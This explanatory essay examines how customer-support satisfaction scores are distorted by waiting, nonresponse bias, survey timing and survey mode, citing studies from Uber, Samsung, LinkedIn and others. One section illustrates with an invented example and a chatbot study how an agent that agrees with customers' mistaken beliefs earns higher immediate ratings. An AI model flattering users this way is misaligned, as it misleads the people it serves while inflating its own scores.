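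Words also have a limited effect after a firm has let a customer down. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues ran an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology included a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies, particularly repeated ones, were less effective than no apology.

### Waiting and expectations

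The effect of waiting on satisfaction depends mainly on how the wait compares with what customers expected. The broadband customer, who waited eight minutes, would probably have minded less if she had expected ten minutes than if she had expected five.

Caruelle, Lervik-Olsen and Gustafsson (2023), in *The clock is ticking—Or is it?*, tested whether satisfaction changes more when a wait is shorter than expected or when it is longer. They asked people to find out the price of a children's meal from a fast-food chain's online chat, actually a chatbot built for the experiment. An earlier group had expected to wait 237 seconds on average, so the researchers made participants wait 92, 237 or 382 seconds. Satisfaction with the whole experience, on a 0-to-100 scale, was 13.7 points higher after the short wait than after the expected one, and 8.9 points lower after the long wait, though the second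 difference could have been chance. Across all their studies, the gain from a shorter wait was 1.66 times as large as the loss from a longer one.

Caruelle and colleagues found that a shorter wait than expected affects customers more than a longer one, but 91% of the 200 store managers they surveyed believed the opposite. They explain the result by how people value time. Customers who lose a few minutes can tell themselves that they would not have done much with them anyway, but they have no reason to play down the value of minutes they save.

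The pattern reverses when the firm has announced a waiting time. In another experiment, 301 people imagined queuing at a supermarket checkout. If the store had displayed an estimate, waiting five minutes longer than expected cut satisfaction with the wait by 28 points, while waiting five minutes less raised it by only 12. Participants saw the overrun as a broken promise. But people who waited too long were not noticeably less satisfied if they had seen an estimate than if they had not. Most of the reversal arose because people whose wait matched the estimate were much more satisfied than people whose wait matched their own guess (71 against 57). So displaying an honest estimate looks like a good idea, even though satisfaction seems to fall sharply when the wait exceeds it.

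In a third study, with waits from 30 seconds to seven and a half minutes, satisfaction with the whole experience began to fall at an accelerating rate once the wait was about 238% longer than expected, or about thirteen and a half minutes for a customer who expects to wait four.

These experiments show that waiting can change the rating of an identical answer. In both chat studies, Caruelle and colleagues excluded participants who did not report the correct price, so nearly everyone in the analysis had received the correct answer. The studies therefore cannot show whether a customer would accept a wrong answer in exchange for a shorter wait. They also concern only the wait before help arrives. A shorter conversation may not raise ratings in the same way, since patients gave slightly higher ratings to longer medical visits.

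### What happened when AI made agents faster

Some firms have given their agents an AI assistant that suggests replies during a chat. If the assistant makes agents faster without changing how many problems they solve, the change in ratings gives some idea of how much customers care about speed.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who provided technical support for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested wording and links to technical documents, which agents could use or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour.

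Nearly all of that gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, a fall of 8.5%, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of chats that ended in a resolution rose by only 1.3 percentage points from a base of 82%, which could be due to chance. Customer ratings hardly changed, as the company's net promoter score, which here concerned the agent, fell by 0.12 points from an average of 80.

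Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tone of customers' messages improved by about half a standard deviation and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%. The chats were also shorter, but ratings did not change. This counts against the idea that speed and a pleasant exchange drive scores, although an average of 80 out of a possible 100 leaves limited room for improvement.

Ratings had more room to rise at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where customers gave an average of 3.46 out of 5 and 35% of ratings were a 1 or 2. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in which the company gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 new agents. Ratings rose by 0.042 points among agents with access. Those agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and the estimated effect of using them every time is 0.18 points.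 But the share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days, about 38%, did not detectably change.

Ratings at Alibaba therefore improved without any sign that agents were solving more problems. Customers may have given higher ratings because they had less to do. Agents took more of a lead in the conversation, and customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues did not test whether this raised the ratings, but it seems a better explanation than speed. Using the assistant in every chat would have made the average chat about 4% shorter, or 19 seconds out of nearly eight minutes, and the software company's customers had not rewarded a much larger time saving.

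The best agents were an exception at both companies. At the software company, the most skilled agents handled slightly more chats per hour with the assistant, but their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. At Alibaba, agents who had previously earned the highest ratings got lower ones, and more of their customers came back within three days. These results are consistent with customers noticing when an agent fails to solve their problem. They don't prove it, because Alibaba's top agents also took longer between replies when they used the assistant, and customers may have rated them lower for that.

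### When the solution counts for more

The findings are consistent with each other if customers give more weight to a solution when they can tell whether their problem was solved. Warmth can then raise a rating because customers enjoy it and, while they can't check the answer, because they take it as a sign that the agent got it right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that believing the problem is solved adds 2 points to a rating, and a friendly manner adds 0.3 because it is pleasant. If customers can check whether the problem is solved, a solution adds 2 points and friendliness adds 0.3. If they cannot check, suppose they would guess that a neutral agent has a 50% chance of being right and a friendly one 70%. Friendliness then adds 0.3 + (0.2 × 2) = 0.7 points, and actually solving the problem adds nothing. In practice, customers usually have some clue about the outcome.

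In Marinova's experiment, visible work on the problem raised ratings far more than warmth did. Kraft-Todd and colleagues showed that doctors who give the same medical information seem more competent when their manner is warmer. Caruelle and colleagues showed that customers who get the same answer are more satisfied when the wait is unexpectedly short.

The central claim that customers give more weight to manner and waiting time when the solution is harder to judge is an inference, because none of these studies varied whether customers could check the answer before rating it. The Australian experiment comes closest to a test. Participants mostly recognised good financial advice on easy topics and had more trouble on hard ones, but they were choosing between advisers, not rating a service. A proper test would give customers right or wrong answers from warm or neutral agents, and let only half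 of them find out whether the answer worked before asking for a rating.

What customers can see may also mislead them, as it did the broadband customer, who could check her connection and found it working.

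## Who answers the survey, and how far does that shift the score?

Most customers do not answer the survey. Samsung's support customers rated 16% of their chats in one large study, and a fundraising platform's customers rated under 6% of their conversations in *What sentiment analysis can't see*. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had ratings for 6% of contacts at a consumer-goods firm. Using every transcript, software estimated average satisfaction at 3.62 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for those who did not.

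A survey score is accurate for all customers only if those who don't answer would have given the same average rating as those who do. Otherwise, the score has nonresponse bias.

### The formula

Let r be the share of customers who answer, R their average rating, and N the average rating that the other customers would have given. The average for everyone is then a weighted mix of the two:

average for everyone = r × R + (1 − r) × N

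The bias is the reported average minus the average for everyone:

bias = R − [r × R + (1 − r) × N] = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Nonresponse bias is the share of customers who did not answer, multiplied by the gap in average score between those who answered and those who did not. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula for surveys at LinkedIn but subtracts in the other order, so its bias is negative when respondents are happier than nonrespondents.

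The formula also works for percentages. In the earlier example, where measured satisfaction is 75% and true satisfaction is 60%, 84 of every 100 customers don't respond, and 48 of those 84 (57%) are satisfied. The gap between respondents and nonrespondents is 17.9 points, and multiplying it by the nonresponse rate of 0.84 gives the bias of 15 points.

An organisation knows its response rate (r) and the respondents' average score (R) exactly, but it cannot learn the non-respondents' average (N) from the survey because they never gave a rating. When few people answer, the bias is almost as large as the gap between R and N. A 10-point gap produces a bias of 5 points if half the customers answer and 9.5 points if 5% do.

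### Why a low response rate does not prove bias

If respondents and non-respondents are equally satisfied on average, non-response does not bias the score, however few people answer. Holbrook, Krosnick and Pfent (2008), in *The Causes and Consequences of Response Rates in Surveys*, point out that non-respondents may be close to a random subset with respect to the survey's questions. A customer who skips the survey because her bus has arrived is no more likely to be unhappy than anyone else. Holbrook and colleagues add that pressing reluctant people to respond can make the data worse, because they may answer carelessly.

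Suppose again that 60% of customers are satisfied. The reported figure depends on how much more often satisfied customers answer than dissatisfied ones:

| Satisfied customers who answer | Dissatisfied customers who answer | Overall response rate | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.6% | 75% |
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 64% | 75% |

A higher response rate does not necessarily make a satisfaction score more accurate. A survey that only 1% of customers answer can be exactly right if respondents are as satisfied as nonrespondents. A survey that 64% answer can be 15 points too high if 75% of respondents but only a third of nonrespondents are satisfied. Shortening a survey may double the number of answers, but it does not reduce the bias if satisfied and dissatisfied customers both become twice as likely to answer.

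Research on household surveys also finds that the response rate is a poor guide to bias. In 2006, the survey methodologist Robert Groves reviewed studies that could measure nonresponse bias, for example by using official records covering everyone in the sample. He found that nonresponse rates explained only about 11% of the variation in bias. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), a meta-analysis of 59 such studies by Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, found that most of the variation was between different estimates from the same survey. One survey can therefore be nearly right about customers' ages and badly wrong about how satisfied they are. Most of these household surveys had much higher response rates than customer surveys do, so the 11% figure may not apply to customer surveys, but their bias still depends on how much respondents differ from nonrespondents as well as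 on the response rate.

Feedback on the auction site eBay had a high response rate but also a large bias. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive. Because buyers and sellers could rate each other, they could compare how often each combination of praise, complaint and silence occurred, and in what order the ratings were left. Dellarocas and Wood used these patterns to estimate how likely a trader was to stay silent after a good or a bad experience.

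They concluded that buyers were satisfied with 78.9% of the transactions, mildly dissatisfied with 20.4% and very dissatisfied with 0.7%. The feedback was therefore about 20 points too favourable. If all the buyers who left positive feedback were satisfied, the formula implies that only about 37% of those who left no feedback were. Some of them probably left none because the seller could retaliate with a bad rating, a risk that support customers rarely face.

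The fundraising platform had a far lower response rate and very favourable ratings, 70% of them 5s. Yet analysis of all the conversations by software suggested that customers who gave ratings were only somewhat happier than the rest. The difference may be small on that platform, or the software may have missed some of it.

### The Samsung chats

*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) estimates how satisfied customers were when they didn't answer the survey, using 166,843 chats about mobile phones from one year of Samsung's live chat service. At the end of a chat, the agent thanked the customer and asked them to rate their overall satisfaction with the chat, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

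Customers rated 16.2% of the chats, with an average score of 3.79 out of 5. 45% of the ratings were the top score and 14% were the bottom score. Two biases that affect online reviews were absent. Customers could not see anyone else's rating, and they had all already chosen a Samsung product, so the ratings did not leave out people who disliked the brand too much to buy one.

Park and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the missing ratings. They first divided the rated chats into dissatisfied (1 or 2) and neutral or positive (3 to 5), putting the 3s in the second group because those chats were worded more like the 4s and 5s. The network, a long short-term memory model, processes a chat one word at a time and carries information forward, so it can use the order of events. The researchers also inserted markers for how long each side took to reply. For example, a customer's pause of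 51 seconds or more counted as long.

Park and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the rated chats and tested it on the other 20%, of which it classified 81% correctly. They had balanced the data by repeating chats from the smaller group, so a program that never predicted dissatisfaction would have been right only about half the time. Without the balancing, that program would have been right about 80% of the time, because about 80% of the ratings were neutral or positive. The network detected 82.5% of the dissatisfied customers, and 78% of the chats it flagged came from dissatisfied customers. A simpler program that used only the emotional tone of the words classified 64% of chats correctly.

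The researchers then ran the network on the chats without ratings. It classified 45.5% of the customers in these chats as neutral or positive, compared with 79.7% of those who gave ratings.

The formula turns these figures into an estimate for the whole service:

everyone = 0.162 × 79.7% + 0.838 × 45.5% = about 51%

bias = 0.838 × (79.7 − 45.5) = about 29 points

On these figures, about 25% of neutral or positive customers answered the survey, but only about 7% of dissatisfied ones did.

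### How reliable the inferred ratings are

The network made mistakes in both directions. Its published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the customers who were not dissatisfied. If the silent customers had been exactly like the ones who gave ratings, it would therefore have flagged about 33% of them, not the true 20%. It actually flagged 54.5%, so false alarms alone do not explain the result. Let d be the true share of dissatisfied customers among the silent:

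0.545 = 0.825 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

This gives d = 55%, almost the same as the raw figure, because at that level the false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel out.

The correction works only if the network is as accurate for customers who gave no rating as for those who did, and some evidence suggests it is not. Three people experienced in handling customer ratings read 100 of the unrated chats and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. The network's agreement with their majority view was 0.296 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the test on rated chats, its agreement with the customers' own ratings works out to about 0.62. The readers may also have been wrong, since they agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.508.

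The network may be less accurate for silent customers because it learned only from customers who stayed to give a rating. Some silent customers leave abruptly because their train is coming, and their chats may look like those of people who left in anger. If the network wrongly flagged 40% of satisfied silent customers as dissatisfied, instead of 20%, then 34% of silent customers would actually be dissatisfied. Satisfaction across the service would be about 68%, and the bias would be about 12 points, less than half the original estimate. Silent customers would still be less satisfied than the others.

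Park and colleagues also mention that customers in India, Canada and Britain answered the survey much less often than Americans but gave similar scores. If customers who didn't answer were mainly dissatisfied, and customers everywhere were about equally happy, scores would probably differ between countries with different response rates. The similar scores are only weak evidence against that explanation, because the reasons for ignoring a survey may vary by country.

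### What the ratings prove without assumptions

An organisation can calculate the best and worst cases instead of guessing what its silent customers thought. If every silent Samsung customer was dissatisfied, the neutral or positive share of all customers would be 0.162 × 79.7%, or about 13%. If every silent customer was neutral or positive, the share would be 13% + 84%, or about 97%.

If the customers who answered gave their real opinion, the true figure must lie between 13% and 97%. The gap between these bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, here 84 percentage points. For the average rating, the bounds are 1.45 and 4.80 out of 5. More chats would not narrow the bounds unless a larger share of customers answered.

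These bounds are too wide to be of much use for managing a call centre, but they show how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions. Reporting 79.7% for the whole service means assuming that customers who didn't respond were as satisfied as those who did, while reporting 51% means assuming that the network can correctly predict how the non-respondents felt. On eBay, where far more people gave feedback, the same calculation puts the share of satisfied buyers between 67% and 99%. Both Dellarocas and Wood's estimate of 78.9% and the 99% suggested by the raw feedback fall within that range.

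### The J-shaped distribution

Samsung's ratings have a J-shaped distribution, with a tall peak at the top score, a smaller one at the bottom and few ratings in between. Online reviews usually look similar. Schoenmueller (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings cluster at the extremes on most of them.

One explanation for extreme ratings is that the experiences themselves are extreme. This is plausible for customer support, where an agent often either fixes the problem or does not. Another is that people with strong feelings are more eager to share them. In an experiment reported in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019), some people had to review their most recent purchase, while others could choose which past purchase to review. Those who could choose gave more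 extreme reviews.

Brandes and colleagues propose that customers with moderate experiences may be just as willing to write a review but are more likely to forget. In their model, a fixed share p of the remaining customers writes a review in each period, and a share a of those who have not written one drops out for good. Out of n customers, the expected number who eventually write a review is:

n × p ÷ [1 − (1 − p) × (1 − a)]

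Suppose equal numbers of customers have extreme and moderate experiences, and 10% of those remaining in each group write a review each day. If 5% of the customers with extreme experiences who haven't written a review then drop out each day, 69 out of 100 eventually write one. If 30% of those with moderate experiences drop out each day instead, only 27 out of 100 do. Extreme reviews therefore outnumber moderate ones by more than two to one, even though both groups were equally willing to write on any given day.

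Brandes and colleagues randomly varied whether customers of a European travel site received an email asking them to review their hotel one, two, five or nine days after their trip. They then compared customers who had received the email with those who had not, the same number of days after travelling. Extreme reviews were about 10% less common among those who had received it. This would be expected if the email mainly prompted reviews from people with moderate experiences who had forgotten to write one. Their model predicts the opposite if the only difference is that people with extreme experiences are keener to write, or if extreme experiences are simply more common.

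### Whether the angry or the indifferent stay silent

If the customers who stay silent are moderately satisfied, the score may be nearly right. The table below uses an invented group of customers in which 20% of those who would give a 1 or a 5 respond, compared with 10% of everyone else. The last column gives Samsung's real ratings.

| Rating | Share of all customers | Response rate | Share of answers | Share of Samsung's ratings |
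|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% | 21% | 23% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 14% | 14% |

The invented survey produces almost the same J shape as Samsung's, but with very little bias. Among respondents, 79% give a 3 or higher and the average rating is 3.7, compared with 80% and 3.6 among all customers. The missing 2s largely offset the missing 3s and 4s. Park and colleagues inferred from a nearly identical set of ratings that the true share giving a 3 or higher was 51%. A manager therefore cannot tell from the shape of the distribution which account is right.

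Park and colleagues favour the view that the angriest customers leave without responding, because they may not want any further communication with the company. The eBay results do not fully fit either account. Traders were less likely to leave feedback when mildly dissatisfied than when satisfied, but the likelihood rose again when they were very dissatisfied.

When nobody asks for a review, the bias can instead lower the score. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, studied four online retailers and found that verified buyers who wrote a review after an email request gave ratings up to half a star higher, on average, than people who wrote one on the website unprompted. The unprompted reviews also became more negative over time, while the prompted ones stayed stable. Some of the difference may come from the influence of earlier reviews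 that people could see, rather than from who chose to write.

These findings may differ because public reviews and private surveys give customers different reasons to respond. An angry customer who posts a public review can warn other buyers and embarrass the company. Answering a private survey after a support chat does neither, and the customer may expect the company to ignore it. That would explain why angry customers are prominent in public reviews but may be missing from support surveys. None of these studies directly compared the two. A company that visibly acts on complaints might also hear from more of its angry customers.

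### Who answers at LinkedIn

LinkedIn had records on every member, so it could learn more about people who didn't answer its survey than most companies can. It surveyed members in its mobile app before and after a major redesign launched in November 2015, asking how likely they were to recommend it. Only about 0.6% responded, so the best-case and worst-case bounds on the score cover almost the entire scale.

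In the United States, 0.96% of members who were actively looking for a job answered the survey, six times the 0.16% rate among those who were not. Job seekers also rated the app much more favorably, with a net promoter score 22.1 points higher. Both differences may be because job seekers had more use for the app.

If the 0.6% response rate also held in the United States, job seekers made up about 55% of the members who could answer but 88% of those who did. Their overrepresentation would raise the reported NPS by about 7 points (33 percentage points multiplied by the 22.1-point difference in scores).

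LinkedIn's own correction was close to that. Duan and colleagues reweighted the answers so that job seekers and very active users counted only in proportion to their share of users. This lowered the American score by 6.5 points, the German score by 10.9 and the Indian score by only 0.6, so the bias evidently varies widely between countries even when the same company asks the same question. Some bias may also remain within each group, since the few job seekers who answered may not be typical, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much.

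Bias does little harm to a comparison between scores if it is the same in both. LinkedIn wanted to know whether members preferred its new app to the old one, but members who dislike a change are more likely to answer a survey in the new version than in the old. The new app's score could therefore be lower partly because different people were answering.

Differences in who answers can also distort comparisons between phone and chat support. If both satisfy 60% of customers, but satisfied customers are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to answer the survey after a call and equally likely after a chat, phone support will score 75% and chat 60%. Two equally good agents can end up 15 points apart in the same way, particularly if one of them can choose which customers to survey.

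## How do the timing and manner of the request change the answer?

The ranking of two agents can also depend on when the survey arrives, even if every customer answers it. In a hypothetical example, two agents each help 100 customers with a fault, and 30 of each agent's customers are wrong about its cause. One agent agrees with everyone, while the other corrects the 30, who dislike being corrected.

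| Average rating | Agent who agrees | Agent who corrects |
|---|---|---|
| At closing: the 30 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| At closing: the other 70 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| At closing: all 100 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| A week later: the 30 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| A week later: the other 70 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| A week later: all 100 | 3.74 | 4.6 |

By the second survey, the 30 customers who got bad advice still have the fault, while the 30 who were corrected do not. The agreeable agent's average has dropped to (70 × 4.7 + 30 × 1.5) ÷ 100 = 3.74, which is now lower than the other agent's.

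Far fewer than 30 wrong beliefs would be enough to cause the reversal. If w is the share of customers who hold one, the agreeable agent's later average is 4.7 − 3.2w, which falls below 4.6 once w passes about 3%. With 30 wrong beliefs, the agreeable agent would still average only 4.57 if the misadvised customers were a tenth as likely as everyone else to answer the later survey.

But a delay helps only if customers learn the truth before they answer. Suppose that after a week only six of each agent's 30 customers have learned it, and the rest answer as they did at closing. The agreeable agent still leads, by 4.51 to 4.36. The scores are equal when about ten of each agent's customers have found out. A week is long enough to learn whether a broadband fault was fixed, but far too short to learn whether pension advice was sound.

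### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed a drop of this kind among 200 people who shopped with help from one of two chatbots. The chatbots' average ratings were similar at first (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5), but after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71.

Waiting to ask does not necessarily lower a satisfaction score. Jackson, Chamberlin and Kroenke (2001), in *Predictors of patient satisfaction*, surveyed 500 adults who came to a walk-in clinic at Walter Reed, an American military hospital, with a physical symptom. Most were seeing that doctor for the first time. The share who rated their care excellent rose from 52% straight after the visit to 59% at two weeks and 63% at three months.

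The reasons for a high rating changed more than the score did. The table gives odds ratios for an "excellent" rating, adjusted for the other factors.

| Factor | Straight after | Two weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor explained the cause | 1.7 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Doctor said how long it would last | 1.8 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Symptom better or gone | – | 3.0 | 2.7 |
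| No further visit needed or expected | – | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Patients leaving the clinic judged how well the doctor had explained things, because they had little else to judge. Two weeks later, they knew whether they felt better. The correlation between patients' first ratings and their ratings at two weeks was only 0.32. Patients who were less than fully satisfied at first but then improved had 5.3 times the odds of giving an "excellent" rating at two weeks, compared with patients who were fully satisfied at first but did not improve.

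However, Jackson and colleagues did not check whether the doctors had been right. Most symptoms of this kind improve, so luck raises some doctors' late ratings and lowers others'. The researchers suggest asking immediately if the aim is to judge the doctor's behaviour, because later answers reflect the patient's health. In customer support, an agent who correctly books an engineer may likewise get a 1 because the engineer never turned up. A delayed rating is better evidence about an agent when the outcome depends mostly on that agent, as it does with a billing correction.

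*Patient satisfaction reported by in-visit and after-visit surveys* (Wongus, Schluterman and colleagues, 2015) found no clear effect of timing at a family practice in Baltimore. Some patients filled in a form during their visit, and others got one by post about 30 days afterwards. The two groups' average answers did not differ significantly on any of 19 comparable questions.

Willingness to recommend the practice averaged 4.50 among the 1,112 people who answered during their visit and 4.40 among the 50 who returned the postal form. This is weak evidence that timing doesn't matter, because the postal group was so small that the published test result (p = 0.37) is consistent with a true fall of about 0.3 points. The two groups were also different people, so the comparison could not show whether individual patients changed their minds. Many patients at Walter Reed did, although the overall share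 of "excellent" ratings moved by only seven percentage points in the first two weeks.

### When the customer learns nothing new

A rating can change over time even without new information. In *Why Would You Choose to Revisit a Dissatisfying Restaurant?*, Pizzi (2015) recalls a working lunch where a dirty plate led a group of researchers to promise never to return. Some months later, one of them suggested the same restaurant.

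*The Temporal Construal of Customer Satisfaction* (Pizzi, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and a field study, which found that people think of a recent experience in concrete details, such as the plate, and of a distant one more abstractly, such as whether it served its purpose. Early ratings therefore depend more on the details, and later ratings more on whether the experience served its purpose.

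Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer would give a call 5 for pleasantness and 2 for usefulness, and that her overall rating is a weighted average of the two:

rating = w × 5 + (1 − w) × 2

If pleasantness has 70% of the weight on the day of the call, she rates the call 4.1. If it has 30% two months later, she rates the call 2.9, although she has learned nothing more about it. If she had rated both aspects 4, the delay would not have changed her overall rating.

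Tatavarthy, Chatterjee and Sharma (2019), in *Exploring the moderating role of construal levels*, report a similar pattern for hotels and restaurants. People who judged a service as close in time gave more weight to the process of being served, while those who judged it as distant gave more weight to the outcome. This is closer to the contrast between an agent's manner and the solution, though hotel guests, unlike support customers, rarely have to wonder whether what they received was correct. A delayed survey would lower the rating of a charming support agent whose fix failed, both because customers would give more weight to the outcome and because they would have discovered the failure.

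In *Survey timing and consumer perceptions of service quality*, O'Neill and Palmer (2001) draw on studies of hospitality, tourism and higher education in Western Australia. They argue that a firm should care most about what customers think when they next decide whether to buy, and that the results of an exit survey may have little to do with this. The link that de Haan and colleagues found between satisfaction and loyalty does not contradict this argument, because it concerned opinions of whole companies.

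Pizzi and colleagues advise managers to ask twice, at once about the details and later about whether the service met the customer's goals.

### The cost of waiting

Surveys sent later usually get fewer answers, from people who remember less. *When to Ask Customers for Feedback* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) reports two field experiments on timing, with over 300,000 consumers in South Korea. In the first, on a travel marketplace, the researchers waited one, five, nine or 13 days after the trip to send a review reminder, and compared each group with customers who got no reminder. The second tested different intervals on a clothing marketplace.

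Reminders backfired when they arrived sooner than the average time customers took to write a review. Jung and colleagues think that a very early reminder feels like pressure, especially to younger people, while a later one revives a fading memory. Customers also need time to try on the clothes. But people become less likely to write anything as their memory fades, so a firm cannot wait indefinitely.

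Timing had a negligible effect on the ratings themselves, which seems to conflict with the results from Walter Reed. The most likely explanation is that travellers know how a trip went by the next day, while patients leaving a clinic do not yet know whether the treatment will work. If so, a delay matters most for services whose results take time to appear. The change of emphasis that Pizzi and colleagues describe may also take more than 13 days.

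Researchers who follow up persistently can still get most people to answer a delayed survey. Jackson and colleagues posted their questionnaire twice, then telephoned patients who had not replied, and received answers from 93% at two weeks and 83% at three months. The postal survey in Baltimore had a response rate of about 8%, which is closer to what a company could expect without that effort.

With so few answers, even a correct ranking takes time to appear. Suppose each of the two invented agents handles 100 contacts a month, and 8% of customers answer a week later, whatever they think. Suppose also that the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the agreeable agent, whose customers are now divided, and 0.7 for the other. The true gap is 0.86 points. After one month, with eight answers each, its standard error is

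√(1.5² ÷ 8 + 0.7² ÷ 8) = about 0.6 points

so chance could easily hide the gap. After four months the standard error is 0.3, and the better agent is clearly ahead. A survey at closing would collect answers faster, but they would point to the wrong agent.

Requests also affect what people write. A study from HKUST (2024), a university in Hong Kong, examined a TripAdvisor programme that asked hotel guests for reviews. Participating hotels received more reviews in total but fewer unprompted ones. Reviews also became shorter and covered more general topics, which makes them less useful to a manager trying to find out what went wrong.

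### When customers know a survey is coming

Customers who expect a survey tend to give lower ratings. Ofir and Simonson (2001), in *In search of negative customer feedback*, showed this in field and laboratory studies, where expecting a survey also made people less willing to buy the service or recommend it. In one of the studies, of 100 customers of a software-service centre, those who had no warning gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 and those who knew they would have to give feedback gave 3.7, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble*. Ratings were lower with a warning in nearly 90% of about 20 studies.

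Half a point is more than the gap between the two invented agents at closing. A company that announces its survey at the start of every phone call, but shows it to chat customers only at the end, could easily conclude that its phone agents are worse.

Ofir and Simonson varied the quality of what people evaluated and found that a warning lowered ratings of good and bad quality alike, which suggests that the warned customers were not simply judging the service more carefully. Ratings fell even when people were told to consider both the positive and the negative aspects. Their main explanation is that people who expect to give an evaluation look for faults, because faults stand out and seem more informative. People who started with low expectations were an exception.

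Customers may also believe that helpful feedback should contain criticism. Ofir, Simonson and Yoon followed this up in *Customer Compliance with Presumed Market Research Goals* by studying what people think their role in market research is. If customers criticise because they think the company wants criticism, some of the fall in ratings has little to do with the service.

Warning customers about the survey in advance is therefore unlikely to make their ratings reflect whether the answers they received were correct. A customer who is looking for faults will notice a long silence or an abrupt reply, but she still can't tell whether the problem is a damaged cable in the street.

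Questions asked before the service may have a similar effect. Ofir and Simonson suggest in *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience* that asking shoppers to state their expectations before they buy can lower their opinion of the experience afterwards. A support form that begins with "What would you like us to do for you today?" might do the same, although the agent presumably needs the answer in order to help.

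### How answering changes customers

A survey can affect what customers do next, which makes it harder to test the score against their later behaviour. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002) reports a field experiment in financial services in which measuring customers' satisfaction changed their purchases, their likelihood of leaving and their profitability. The effects grew for months and were still there a year later.

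Answering a survey can change customers' later behavior, and not always to the firm's benefit. Dholakia, Singh and Westbrook (2010), in *Understanding the Effects of Post-Service Experience Surveys*, studied quick oil change businesses. Customers who took part in a survey delayed their next visit but came back sooner for the ones after that. Dholakia and colleagues attribute this to what customers infer while answering, and warn firms not to survey them too often.

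A firm that tracks only the customers it surveyed cannot tell how much of their behaviour is due to the survey. It needs to compare them with similar customers it did not survey. This also applies when the later outcome is repeat contact, since a survey might remind someone to ring again about a problem she had given up on.

Karaman (2026) had such a comparison group in *The asymmetric effects of posting an online review on future spending*, because a hotel company had sent requests for online reviews to customers at random. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Asking for online reviews can affect what customers spend next* that all of the customers had already completed a survey. The study therefore concerns the further step of posting a public review.

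Customers who choose to post may differ from those who don't, so comparing their spending directly would be misleading. Karaman used the random requests to get around this. In its simplest form, the method is:

effect of posting = difference in average spending between invited and uninvited customers ÷ difference in the share who posted

For example, suppose 10% of invited customers and 4% of uninvited ones post a review, and invited customers later spend £3 less on average. The estimate is then −£3 ÷ 0.06, or £50 less for each customer who posted because of the request. This assumes that the request affects spending only by getting people to post. If the email itself annoyed some customers and they spent less as a result, the £50 would include that drop as well as the effect of posting.

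Karaman found that posting a review reduced customers' later spending on average. It didn't affect spending by the most satisfied customers, but dissatisfied ones spent less. The most loyal customers spent less after posting if they were anything short of perfectly satisfied, even if their review was positive. Perhaps putting a small disappointment into words makes it harder to forget, but the study does not establish the reason.

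Frequent rating requests can also change an experience while it is still going on. *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on eight studies and eight replications by Stephanie Hong and Ed O'Brien. These had 16,311 participants in all, and the activities included games, food, songs, videos and artwork. Repeated ratings drew people's attention to small changes. Their enjoyment fell faster when an experience was getting less appealing, and they noticed improvements more when it was getting better. Most tests of whether annoyance at the requests explained the results found that it did not.

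Some chat services ask for a thumbs up or down after each message. If these findings carry over, the extra questions would make a customer more aware that a conversation is making no progress, and more pleased if the agent is getting closer to finding the fault. This is only a guess, because the experiments involved pastimes rather than problems. Still, it suggests that a company should not treat ten ratings from one conversation as ten independent opinions.

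### Spoken and written answers

People also answer differently when they hear a question than when they read it. Dillman's *Response rate and measurement differences in mixed-mode surveys* describes a survey of 8,999 households that began with four methods: telephone interviews, post, an automated voice system and the internet. The researchers then contacted people who had not responded, using a different method, either telephone or post.

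People who heard satisfaction questions were significantly more likely to give the most positive answer than people who read them. A recency effect, in which listeners favour the last option they hear, did not account for the difference. Politeness towards an interviewer cannot fully explain it either, because the automated system had no interviewer.

The second attempt raised the response rate but generally did not make the respondents more demographically representative.

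Suppose a company surveys its callers by recorded voice and its chat customers on screen. Phone support will probably collect more 5s, even if both groups are equally happy. If the company then replaces the recorded voice with a text message, the phone agents' scores may drop even though their work hasn't changed.

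## What happens when staff are judged by the score?

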